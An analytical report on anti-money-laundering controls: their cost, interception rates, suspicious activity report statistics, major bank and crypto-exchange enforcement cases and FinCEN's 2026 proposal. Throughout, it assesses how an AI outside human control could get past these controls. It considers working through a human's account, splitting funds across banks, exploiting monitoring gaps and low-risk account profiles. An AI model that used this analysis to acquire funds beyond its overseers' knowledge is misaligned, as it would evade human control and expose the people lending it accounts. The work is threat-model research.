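The claim that the controls cost a hundred times what they recover comes from Pol's comparison of $300 billion spent with $3 billion recovered. Other estimates of the spending are similar in size. ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing* reports estimates of $213.9 billion for 2020 and $274.1 billion for 2022, and Public Accountant puts it at more than $200 billion, based on findings by the consultancy Forrester.

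These totals come from surveys, often with a commercial sponsor. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, commissioned one such study of the UK in 2020. Oxford Economics interviewed the people who oversee compliance at 301 financial firms by telephone and used their answers to estimate the cost. Those people know their compliance budgets best, but they have some reason to make them look large, and the sponsor benefits if compliance looks expensive enough to be worth automating.

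Even if the totals are right, they mainly show what honest businesses pay. A control could cost far more than it is worth and still keep out an actor that cannot pass it, so the ratio matters more for whether governments should keep the controls than for whether an AI could get through them.

### Does the money that nobody seizes matter?

Defenders of the controls reply that the interception rate measures only part of what the controls do. Pietschmann and Walker, whose figure critics often use, say that the main purpose of money-laundering laws is to let authorities follow the money, uncover the crimes behind it and dismantle the groups responsible. The controls can work without changing the interception rate, as when bank records help convict a trafficker whose money is long gone, or when a would-be fraudster gives up because he sees no safe way to collect the money.

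There is no agreement on what else to measure. Ferwerda (2018) asked policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors around the EU what the policy's goal was. Some said it was to reduce laundering, while others mentioned fighting drug crime or tax evasion, confiscating assets, or simply complying with FATF's Recommendations. Pol calls the interception rate an "interim proxy" for effectiveness in *Uncomfortable truths* (2018), and complains in the 2020 paper that governments never set measurable targets for reducing crime.

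If the controls deter much crime, the effect is hard to find. Reuter and Edwin Truman explained why in an early study, *Chasing Dirty Money*, quoted in Public Accountant. High-level dealers are the only ones who need professional laundering, and they receive at most 25% of the retail price of cocaine and heroin. Doubling the cost of laundering from 5% to 10% of the money laundered would be "a massive achievement", they write, but it would raise the retail price by at most 1.25%, because the extra 5% applies to no more than a quarter of that price.

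An effect that small would disappear among ordinary price movements. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which campaigns against these rules, quotes Britain's National Crime Agency as reporting that cocaine prices fell by about 30% during 2022. It treats this fall, and a 60% rise in the number of drug users worldwide between 1990 and 2021, as signs that the controls have failed. But the world's population grew by about half between 1990 and 2021, and drug prices also depend on how much farmers and traffickers produce. The figures do not show how much crime there would have been without the controls.

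Others have looked for an effect and found little evidence of one. Kathryn Westmore of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Public Accountant that laundering does not appear to be substantially harder than it was before the rules. In 2024, Australia's Attorney-General's Department tried to assess how the country's latest reforms would affect crime, but said a lack of evidence limited its conclusions.

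There is some evidence that the controls change where criminals put their money. The *Applied Economics* research covered 26 EU countries over ten years, and its title in the press summary suggests aggressive enforcement may be fuelling laundering through trade, where criminals hide money behind imports and exports. El Khoury also thinks much laundering now bypasses the formal financial system. Criminals who switch to other routes have been deterred from using banks, even if the crime continues.

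### The fee as a tax

The amount criminals pay for these detours is a second measure of how well the controls work. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) compares the controls to a tax and draws its figures from research on six Dutch police cases between 2003 and 2011. In each case, the police arrested people who organised the smuggling of drug money from the Netherlands to Colombia. Researchers worked out the costs from financial records the police seized, some of which were detailed spreadsheets.

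A typical shipment was worth €300,000. The organisers paid 3% to change small banknotes into €500 notes, 2 to 3% to the courier and 0.5% for flights. They also had to cover luggage, their own pay, the broker's profit and occasional losses when police caught a courier. The researchers put the full cost at 10 to 15%, with a recorded maximum of 17%. These figures exclude the cost of getting the money into Colombian banks. An ordinary bank transfer would have cost about 0.5%.

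On these figures, the traffickers paid around 100 times as much to avoid the banks as they would have lost at an average interception rate of 0.1%. The difference grows if the money has to move repeatedly. An actor that pays 12% each time it moves its whole fund keeps 53% after five moves (0.88⁵). With an average loss of 0.1% per move, it would keep 99.5%.

Readers of the Moneyness article objected that six cases cannot show how many traffickers used couriers and how many used a bank, and that the researchers themselves did not claim that the controls work. One reader pointed out that most of the fee goes to other criminals, so the criminal economy loses much less than the individual trafficker. This objection is relevant to crime policy but matters less here, because an AI trying to build up a fund would lose the fee whoever received it.

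The figures are also old. Reuter and Truman's 5% and 10% come from an example in a book published in 2004, the last of the Dutch cases dates from 2011, and euro-area central banks stopped issuing the €500 note in 2019. Competition among launderers and the spread of cryptocurrency could have lowered fees since then, while tougher checks could have raised them. An AI whose earnings are already digital would not need to smuggle cash. The Dutch figures show that a control can impose a large cost without intercepting anything, but they are a poor guide to what an AI would pay to use somebody's account.

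### What an average hides

The interception rate also says little about the risk to any one actor. Suppose that authorities catch a share *p* of actors each year, and that each of those actors loses a fraction *f* of its money. If all the actors have the same amount, then:

average loss = *p* × *f*

An average loss of 0.1% could mean that authorities catch 2% of actors and take 5% of their money (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). It could also mean that they catch 0.1% of actors and take everything (0.001 × 1 = 0.001). The difference matters to an actor planning for the long term. If the risk stays constant for ten years, an actor in the first case has an 18% chance of being caught at least once and loses 5% of its money each time. In the second case, the chance is 1%, but an actor that is caught loses all of its money.

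Public Accountant cites research suggesting that money launderers in the United States face less than a 5% risk of conviction. If the chance of being caught were as high as 5%, and launderers lost an average of 0.1% of their money, those who were caught would lose only 2% of theirs. This is only an illustration, because the two figures describe different groups and perhaps different periods, but it shows that launderers can face a noticeable risk of getting caught even when very little of their money is intercepted.

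An average interception rate also doesn't show the risk to an actor of a particular size. Suppose 1,000 actors have $100,000 each and one has $100 million, for a total of $200 million. If authorities intercept 0.1% of the total, they take $200,000. That could be everything two of the small actors have, or it could be 0.2% of the large one's money, with no loss to the small actors.

### The risk to an AI

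Interception rates don't measure how often banks refuse applicants they cannot identify, which is the control that matters most to an AI with no human help. A refusal leaves no money to seize, so it does not count as interception. The rate could still be 0.1% if banks turned away every such applicant, so the low rates are poor evidence that an AI could open an account.

Figures for human criminals are more relevant once an AI can use a person's account. Its chance of being caught, *p*, would then depend mostly on what it did. If it stole money, the victims could complain and the police would have a crime to investigate, so those figures would be a reasonable starting point. If it earned its money honestly, there would be no victims and no crime to investigate, so *p* would probably be lower.

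An AI's *f*, however, could be much higher. A customer whose account is frozen can telephone the bank, bring documents to a branch, hire a lawyer or go to court, but an AI cannot do any of this in its own name. Europol found that about half the value of frozen assets is eventually confiscated, which suggests that people often do not lose frozen assets for good. An AI whose human front refused to come forward would lose everything in the account, even if no court ever found that the money came from crime.

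Spreading the money across several accounts would reduce the damage from any one freeze but make a freeze more likely. If each account has a 2% chance of being frozen in a year, and the risks are independent, an AI with ten equal accounts has an 18% chance of losing at least one of them. On average it still loses 2% of its money a year, the same as with a single account.

Unlike a human launderer, an AI can't be stopped by imprisonment, and it could try again elsewhere after an account was frozen. Deterrence would therefore have to work through the people who help it.

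A person who lends an AI an account can usually empty it, and the AI could not sue to get the money back. Interception rates would not count this theft, even though the requirement for a named human would have caused the loss.

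## What becomes of the millions of suspicious activity reports?

Firms in the United States filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025. IRS criminal investigators opened perhaps 275 cases because of a SAR. Investigators also search old reports when they already have a suspect, so the others are not necessarily wasted. A bank can close an account because of the same suspicion that led it to file a report, and this may be a greater threat to an AI with no legal identity than any investigation.

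### How many reports firms file

The US total has risen by about 12% in three years, from 4.3 million, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* attributes about 45% of that year's SARs to ten large firms. US firms also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in 2025. They must file one whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious. An AI that earned and spent its money online would rarely trigger one.

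The number of SARs filed in the United Kingdom has fallen slightly. Firms submitted 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* gives 872,000 for the year before and a peak of roughly 901,000 in 2021–22. Banks filed at least 84% of the latest total, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*.

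The Netherlands, with about a quarter of Britain's population, received almost 3.5 million reports in 2024, up from 2.3 million in 2023, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025). Dutch firms must report *unusual* transactions, a much wider category, and the national intelligence unit decides which ones are suspicious. This definition can distort a European average. ACAMS's *Suspicious activity reporting varies significantly across Europe* puts the 2017 average for banks in the 12 largest European markets at 254 reports each without the Dutch unusual transactions, and 545 with them. A country's total therefore depends on what its law requires firms to report as well as how much crime it has.

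### How many lead to anything

Nobody tracks the outcome of every report, and the best-known studies each counted something different. Europol found in 2017 that about a tenth of the reports sent to EU financial intelligence units were investigated further. The share that led to a charge or conviction must be smaller, because not every investigation leads to one.

The lowest well-known figure, 4%, comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by a lobby group for large US banks. Its 19 participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Some of the banks recorded inquiries from law enforcement, and at the median bank about 4% of SARs led to an inquiry. This figure leaves out cases where an officer read a report in the government's database but never contacted the bank, so the true rate of follow-up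 was probably higher. The Bank Policy Institute later dropped this qualification, writing that only about 4% of the SARs "resulted in any follow-up from law enforcement".

A third way to count is to start from the investigations. FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the cases IRS criminal investigators opened in 2025 began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, and that 89.3% of those began with a SAR. About one case in ten therefore started with a SAR. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimated from earlier years that the agency opened 2,631 cases. That gives:

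2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 ≈ 275 cases

Anthony compares the 275 with all 28.7 million reports of every kind, most of which concern cash. He also reads the 11.7% as the share that began with a SAR, but it covers every type of filing. It is fairer to compare the 275 with the 4.8 million SARs, which gives about one tax investigation for every 17,500 SARs. That rate is still very low, but it covers only one agency.

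The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" Bank Secrecy Act reports in 2025, and 2,795 such people were convicted, but FinCEN does not say how many of these cases began with a report or would have failed without one. *Bank Secrecy Act*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether Bank Secrecy Act reports were useful. GAO's 2024 report, *Anti-money laundering*, found no comprehensive government-wide data on what illicit finance investigations achieve.

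In Britain, one type of report has a clearer outcome. A firm that suspects it is about to handle criminal property can ask the authorities for consent first, which gives them a chance to act before the money moves. Firms made 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The requests made up only about 7% of British reports. They led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as account freezes, or about one for every 28 requests. The authorities took 2.8 days on average to decide and denied suspects a record £382.6 million.

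### Why so few succeed

Most alerts are false because most customers are honest. Suppose a bank has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 are using their accounts illicitly. Its monitoring system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- True alerts: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- False alerts: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990
- Share of alerts that are true: 900 ÷ 100,890 = 0.9%

More than 99% of the customers the system flags are therefore honest, even though it correctly clears 99% of honest customers. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. The table shows how the results change if the bank improves the system.

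| Illicit customers caught | Honest customers flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 99,990 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

The share of alerts that are right depends mostly on how many honest customers the bank flags, and catching every illicit customer would hardly change it. Human reviewers help by dismissing false alerts. If the bank's staff dismissed 95% of the false alerts in the first row and kept 90% of the true ones, they would file about 5,800 reports, of which 14% would be right. These numbers are invented, but they show that a bank could do its job well and still send the authorities mostly false leads.

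The problem is worse when the target is rarer. If an AI outside human control ran ten of those 10 million accounts, the system in the first row would flag nine of the ten, along with about 100,000 other accounts. Signs that software is operating an account would not narrow the search much, because some banks now let customers' own software agents access their accounts.

Banks also have good reason to file reports they think are unnecessary. Supervisors can punish a bank for filing a report late or not at all, but an unnecessary report takes only staff time. Banks therefore file some reports just to protect themselves, a practice called *defensive filing*. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, which presented the banks' case to the US Senate in 2018, compares their position to that of police officers who are most likely to be fired for a ticket they didn't write or an arrest they didn't make.

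The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in suspicious activity reporting warrants another look* estimates that banks would have filed about 600,000 reports in 2014 if filings had followed their trend from before the September 2001 attacks. Banks filed 927,000, although their legal duty to file had not changed. Defensive filing is a likely cause, but the growth of online banking and better monitoring software could also have raised the total.

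There are also too few investigators to follow up most reports. Even if IRS criminal investigators had started each of their estimated 2,631 cases from a SAR, more than 99.9% of the year's SARs would not have led to an IRS case. Other agencies have their own staff, but none could open millions of cases. More reports would therefore not lead to many more investigations, and better reports would mainly help investigators choose which cases to open.

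Reports also arrive late, because US banks have far longer to file them than a payment takes to go through. The authorities are much better at stopping funds when a victim reports the theft. FinCEN has a rapid response programme that asks its foreign counterparts to stop stolen funds, and in 2025 those counterparts froze $182.2 million of the $362.6 million reported to the programme, about half. If an AI earned its money honestly, there would be no victim to report it.

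### Would better software change the arithmetic?

Older monitoring systems apply fixed rules, such as flagging any account that pays out most of a large deposit within a day. Newer ones use machine learning to compare transactions with patterns from past laundering cases. FinCEN's acting director told Congress in 2023 that new technology might find more suspicious activity with fewer false alerts. According to GAO's 2024 report *Anti-money laundering*, some firms have struggled to get examiners to approve machine-learning systems, which have no visible rules to inspect. Examiners wanted those firms to run the old and new systems side by side to show that the new one caught everything the old one did.

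That test could defeat part of the purpose of a new system. The largest gains in the table come from removing false alerts, which a system cannot do if it has to reproduce every old alert.

Banks also rarely learn which of their reports were right. Representatives of financial firms asked for more feedback in all seven group interviews that GAO held. Without it, a bank can train its software only on its own past decisions to file, and if many of those were defensive, the software will recommend defensive filings too. Machine learning could still cut the number of false alerts substantially, especially for frauds that victims later confirm. But there are few, if any, confirmed cases of an AI with honest earnings to train it on.

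A bank also sees only its own part of a customer's activity. US law lets registered firms share information with one another about suspected laundering. More than 7,200 have signed up, but only about 65,000 SARs, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in 2025. FinCEN has since clarified what banks may share in real time to stop scams (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The Bank Policy Institute welcomed this but wants Congress to write the protection for banks that share information into law. Sharing could do more than better software to expose an AI that kept modest accounts at several banks, since each account might look ordinary by itself.

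### Recent changes to reporting duties

The US government is trying to reduce the number of reports that are of little use. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they don't have to file a SAR merely because a cash transaction is close to $10,000, or document every decision not to file. This could save a lot of work, since in a 2018 survey potential structuring made up 18% of alerts at the banks that sorted them by type.

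In January 2026 FinCEN delayed until January 2028 the requirement that investment advisers file SARs. FinCEN's larger proposal of April 2026, on anti-money-laundering programmes, would not change the reporting requirements themselves, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out. It was still a proposal in October, when Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* on a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

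The Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds, and may also take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). GAO's 2020 report *Anti-money laundering* found that doubling the SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 would have cut filings by 21% in 2018, and doubling the cash threshold would have cut cash reports by 65%. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they feared losing intelligence, while some industry groups supported the change because it would lower banks' costs.

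Giving weight to a long customer relationship would help an AI agent that worked through its owner's twenty-year-old account, but not one that worked through a company formed for it last month. The first agent would benefit from the bank's trust in the owner, even though that trust is no evidence of who is making the payments now.

### The archive

Defenders of the system say the reports are mainly useful as a searchable archive, which a count of new investigations doesn't measure. A report that nobody reads this year may help police in five years, when they arrest someone and want to know where the money went. The National Crime Agency adds that analysts can use old reports to study suspicious activity before and after an event such as a terrorist attack.

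US investigators ran more than 63.9 million searches of Bank Secrecy Act data in 2025, though a search may find nothing. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report and found that more than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These staff most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding existing cases. That is consistent with figures for 2025, when about 70% of the cases IRS criminal investigators opened had a main suspect who appeared in a SAR, but only about 10% began with a SAR.

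It is harder to say how much the archive contributed to those cases, since a suspect's name can appear in a report that made no difference. In FinCEN's own survey, 91% of users considered the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. GAO found that between 2% and 10% of recipients had answered earlier versions. The evidence on cash reports is better. From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in those years, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). SARs are probably more useful than cash reports, because a bank files one only when something looks wrong.

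Anthony argues that if the reports help mainly after the police have noticed a crime, the police should need a warrant to get them. To show how modest the help can be, he quotes a former FinCEN director who asked the FBI how it used the data and learned that the reports were a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

If an AI were using the account, that name would lead investigators to the person who had opened it. They could then ask thousands of financial firms at once whether that person had other accounts. Investigators made such requests about 6,883 people or companies in 2025 and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine each. But they would first need a reason to ask about that person.

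### When the bank simply closes the account

A bank can close an account on suspicion alone if the alerts keep coming and the customer's answers are poor, even if no investigator is involved and no crime has occurred. There is little direct evidence of how often banks do this, and FinCEN's yearly review does not count closures. ACAMS quotes a specialist, Evstropova, who says that Swiss bankers may file few reports but that firms may drop a customer they suspect. In those cases, the number of reports understates the effect of the controls.

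Keeping a suspicious customer is expensive, which gives banks a reason to close the account. The 19 banks in the 2018 survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, and GAO found that reporting made up 28% of compliance costs on average at a different group of 11 banks. Applying that share to the $2.4 billion gives roughly $1,000 for each SAR filed. The estimate is crude, partly because it ignores the cost of the cash reports, but a bank that earns less than that from a small business account has little reason to investigate the account a second time.

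Honest customers lose their accounts because of this caution. If the bank in the earlier example closed one in twenty of the accounts its system flagged, without looking further, it would lose about 5,000 customers, of whom only 45 would be illicit. Anthony counts people who lose their accounts this way among those harmed by the Bank Secrecy Act.

A person whose account is closed can usually apply elsewhere with the same passport. An AI would have to persuade its human helper to go through the checks again, or find another helper. The bank would also normally pay the remaining balance to the named customer. The risk of closure is small for an agent that makes ordinary payments from its owner's long-standing account, and much greater for one whose new company suddenly receives large sums from strangers. Closure therefore does more to limit how fast an AI could build up money than to prevent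 it from having an account.

The bank may call the customer before it decides. In September 2026, FinCEN and other regulators confirmed that banks may talk to a customer about possible fraud even after filing a SAR, as long as they do not reveal the report, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. An owner who had left everything to an agent might not be able to explain who was paying the company or why, which would make the bank more suspicious. The call might also be the owner's first reason in months to check the account.

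## What do the failures of large banks and exchanges show?

Several very large banks have failed for years to monitor much of the money passing through them, and a bank can report only what it notices. These banks mostly failed to monitor their customers rather than to identify them. The gaps would have helped an AI that could already use a person's account, but not one that still needed somebody to open it. Two cryptocurrency exchanges went further and let customers trade without proving who they were.

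| Firm | What was missing | Period | How it came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Monitoring of money from its Mexican affiliate | 2006–2010 | An investigation into drug money | $1.9 billion |
| Danske Bank | Checks on foreign customers in Estonia | 2007–2015 | A whistleblower, then the press | About $2 billion |
| TD Bank | Monitoring of most payments | 2014–2023 | A criminal investigation in New Jersey | About $3 billion |
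| Binance | Identity checks and suspicious activity reports | 2017–2022 | A US criminal investigation | $4.3 billion |
| OKX | Identity checks and a US licence | 2018–2024 | An FBI investigation | $0.5 billion |
| Bank of America | Effective monitoring and prompt reports | 2018–2025 | Bank examiners | $1.2 billion |

### Four banks

HSBC's US arm handled dollar payments for its sister bank in Mexico. Because it gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from that bank. US prosecutors found that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through HSBC. Some of them deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash a day at Mexican branches, using boxes made to fit the tellers' windows. US customs investigators came across the accounts while following drug money. In 2012 HSBC accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which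 prosecutors drop the charges if the firm keeps to the terms.

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired its Estonian branch in 2007. The branch served thousands of customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them shell companies with owners in Russia and other former Soviet states. Danske later hired a law firm, which counted about €200 billion in payments by these customers. The firm found most of the customers it examined suspicious but did not estimate how much of the money was criminal. The branch ran its own computer system and kept many documents in Estonian or Russian, so head office in Copenhagen could see little of what happened there. Howard Wilkinson, a manager at the branch, warned his superiors in 2013. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to defrauding US banks, which had moved dollars for the branch after Danske misled them about its controls.

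TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, chose not to automatically monitor domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and many other payments. This left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to Westfair Online. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* dates the bank's wider failure from January 2014 and blames executives who kept to a "flat cost paradigm". Legal Newsline's *TD Bank pleads guilty in $1.8B resolution over money laundering violations* (2024) explains this as a limit on compliance spending.

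Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties for Bank Secrecy Act* reports that criminal networks laundered more than $670 million through TD, about 0.004% of the unmonitored volume. Most of the rest was presumably wages, rent and other ordinary payments, although the $670 million covers only the networks that investigators found. Some of the criminals had help from inside the bank. Prosecutors said five employees conspired to open and maintain accounts that sent $39 million to Colombia.

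TD became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, as ASIS's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* notes. US law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering programme. According to Monaco, in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*, prosecutors had never before sought the maximum. They counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023:

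3,591 days × $500,000 ≈ $1.8 billion

That is close to the total TD agreed to pay the Justice Department. Regulators' fines brought the total to about $3 billion, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea*, and regulators also capped the bank's assets. The cap may do more harm than the fines to a bank that wants to grow.

The most important case of 2026 involves Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States. In October it admitted that it had "willfully" broken the Bank Secrecy Act for more than seven years. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) explains that in civil cases the government can prove wilfulness by showing only reckless disregard or wilful blindness, so the bank has not admitted that it meant to help launderers.

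Bank of America failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. Over $1 billion of that involved what the government treats as priority risks, such as Chinese money-laundering networks, according to the Treasury announcement carried in *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). The bank must pay a third party to review its records and report what the bank missed.

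The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was harsher. Its statement, reported in *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), says Bank of America knew for years that potentially suspicious activity was not reaching its investigators. The bank's auditors missed problems that examiners later found. In December 2024 the OCC ordered the bank to repair its programme, but more than a year later some of this activity still wasn't being passed to investigators. The bank replied that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and was "far along" with the repairs.

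Some reports make Bank of America's penalty look larger than it was. FinCEN's $1.2 billion already includes the OCC's $750 million, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*.

### Two exchanges

Until August 2021, a customer could open a basic account at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, with only an email address. The customer could then withdraw up to two bitcoin a day, worth roughly $60,000 to $100,000 that summer. FinCEN found that Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions and had never filed a suspicious activity report with it. The company pleaded guilty in November 2023. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

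OKX officially barred American customers but continued to serve them, and for years it let retail customers trade without identifying themselves. At least one employee encouraged a customer to give false information. US prosecutors said the exchange had handled more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions and criminal proceeds. It pleaded guilty in February 2025 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

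The two exchange cases matter more to an AI without human help than the $18.3 trillion at TD does. Software can obtain an email address, so it could have met Binance's requirements for a basic account by itself. At TD it would still have needed a person to pass the identity check, however little the bank did afterwards. Both exchanges have since made identification compulsory.

### Are the other firms any better?

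Authorities fine the firms they catch, so fined firms probably have weaker controls than average. Their failures therefore do not prove that controls are weak everywhere, although critics often cite them as proof. Fines can also understate how common failures are, because they leave out banks whose failures nobody has found. Ten fines among 100 banks could mean that ten banks had serious gaps and supervisors found them all, or equally that fifty had gaps and supervisors found a fifth of them.

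Even if these firms aren't typical, their failures show that large sums can pass through weak controls at a major firm for a long time. Each failure lasted at least four years, and TD's lasted almost ten. If the second-largest and tenth-largest banks in the United States both had serious gaps, then many millions of accounts had weak monitoring, even if smaller banks had none of these problems.

A criminal needs only one bank that will take him, even if the average bank is strict, but he would have to find it. Anyone who signed up to Binance could see that it didn't check identities, whereas TD's customers had no list of the payments that its software didn't monitor. The public usually learns about a gap in monitoring when the authorities announce a penalty, and by then the bank is under pressure to close it.

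The cases also show that much of the evidence can survive when monitoring fails. Danske's lawyers could still examine the payments of about 15,000 customers, including some payments more than ten years old, and Bank of America's review will depend on the same kind of records. A customer who got past a bank's monitoring in 2019 may therefore still face questions in 2027. At Danske, the records often led only to a shell company, so investigators could trace payments more easily than they could identify the owners.

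If an AI used a person's account, a late review would expose the person first and do little to recover money the AI had already spent on computing power. Controls this slow threaten someone who wants to keep the money, or stay out of prison, much more than an actor that needs the money for only two or three years.

### Saving money and making it

Few of these failures were purely technical. The closest to honest mistakes were the 475 apparent violations that Bank of America settled separately with the Treasury's sanctions office for $11.6 million. Technical and human errors sent some payments through banks under sanctions, and staff were slow to add new names to the watchlists. The office considered the violations "non-egregious", and the settlement was about 1% of the total penalty.

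The larger gaps had technical causes that the banks had decided not to pay to fix. TD could have monitored the payments it was missing, but it held down its spending. Danske planned to move its Baltic business onto the group's computer system but dropped the plan in 2008 because it would cost too much. Officials said that Bank of America had put revenue first, limited its compliance resources, and at times relied on law enforcement to point out suspicious activity (Brown, 2026, *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*).

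The exchanges had a different motive. They earned fees from customers whom proper checks would have delayed or turned away. Danske's Estonian branch did too. Danske put its gross income from the foreign customers at 1.5 billion kroner, or about €200 million. That is 0.1% of the €200 billion they moved, whereas Dutch traffickers paid 10 to 15% to avoid the banks by smuggling cash. The customers had other costs, such as setting up the shell companies, but a bank that doesn't check its customers properly is clearly a cheap way to move money.

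An AI could benefit from a gap in monitoring caused by cost-cutting even if the bank did not know the AI existed. TD did not choose which customers to leave unmonitored, so small accounts benefited as much as large ones. Such a gap lasts until a supervisor forces the bank to spend more.

A bank would deliberately overlook an AI's account only if the account earned enough to justify the risk. At Danske's rate, an account that moved $1 million a year would earn the bank $1,000, roughly what a US bank spends on one suspicious activity report. No banker would risk prosecution for that amount. The exchanges are a partial exception, because they set one policy for all their customers, and a small account could benefit from a policy meant to attract millions of others. But they also changed that policy for everyone once keeping it became more dangerous than losing the customers. An AI that depended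 on a firm's greed could suddenly lose its access, along with any money the firm refused to release.

Large firms have kept failing despite fines that should make ignoring money laundering less profitable. Danske's forfeiture was about ten times what it had earned from the customers. Bank of America's failures began about five years after the HSBC settlement and continued for almost nine months after TD's guilty plea. Morrison Foerster reports that in August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS $125 million, its second penalty against the firm. American Express was fined $350 million the week before Bank of America's penalty. Either the fines are too small or too late to change how large firms behave, or the firms that did change are missing from this list because regulators no longer have a reason to act against them.

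### Would FinCEN's 2026 proposal weaken enforcement?

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to limit when it would punish a bank for a poor anti-money-laundering programme. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) separates *establishing* a programme (designing it and keeping it up to date) from *maintaining* it (carrying it out). If a bank had established its programme properly, FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action unless there was a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. The same limit would apply to significant action by the banking supervisors, who would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice except in urgent cases.

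The Treasury argues that supervisors have spent too much effort on paperwork. FinCEN quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint about a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Banks objected to an earlier proposal in 2024 partly because they feared that examiners would still penalise them for moving staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. If banks could move staff without being penalised, they might file fewer defensive reports and investigate more of the cases that matter. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* adds that no bank can detect everything, and that the proposal accepts this.

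Critics say that banks and supervisors would not know what counts as a "significant or systemic failure." Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* points out that no statute defines this and other terms in the proposal, and that FinCEN itself repeatedly asks whether they need more explanation. A bank could use that uncertainty to argue that each failure was isolated. FinCEN's new role might restrain the other supervisors, or FinCEN might learn of more cases and add penalties of its own, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* suggests.

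Some lawyers expect FinCEN's proposed rule to change little. According to Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026), FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the agency acted against "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures", so the proposal would largely turn an existing policy into a rule. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) doubts that banks would run their programmes very differently.

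The proposal would probably not have protected TD or Bank of America. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* gives examples of serious failure, including processes that leave higher risks inadequately covered and data problems that materially impair a bank's ability to deal with them. A bank that fails to monitor trillions of dollars properly would struggle to argue that neither applies.

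The greater danger is that supervisors would wait too long to act on smaller problems. Bank of America made slow progress even under a formal order, and under the new rule a supervisor might have to show that a failure was significant before issuing such an order. A failure that looks minor can be the early stage of a large one. But supervisors who spent less time on trivial faults would have more time to look for serious ones, and there is no good evidence on which effect would be stronger.

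For an AI with a small, ordinary-looking account, the change in priorities may matter more than the change in enforcement. The proposal encourages banks to shift attention away from lower-risk customers, and a translation company that earns €3,000 a month would normally be one of them. If a bank failed to notice that an AI was running the company alone, FinCEN would probably regard that as an isolated lapse. The bank would still have to identify the company's owner, because the proposal doesn't change that duty. FinCEN would also give banks credit for using effective new tools, including AI, which might let them keep monitoring customers who no longer justify a human reviewer's time.

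The public comment period closed on 9 June 2026, and the rule was still a proposal in late October. FinCEN has suggested giving firms 12 months to comply after it issues the final rule, so banks probably won't have to meet the new requirements before late 2027.

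## Where do the rules ask for little or nothing?

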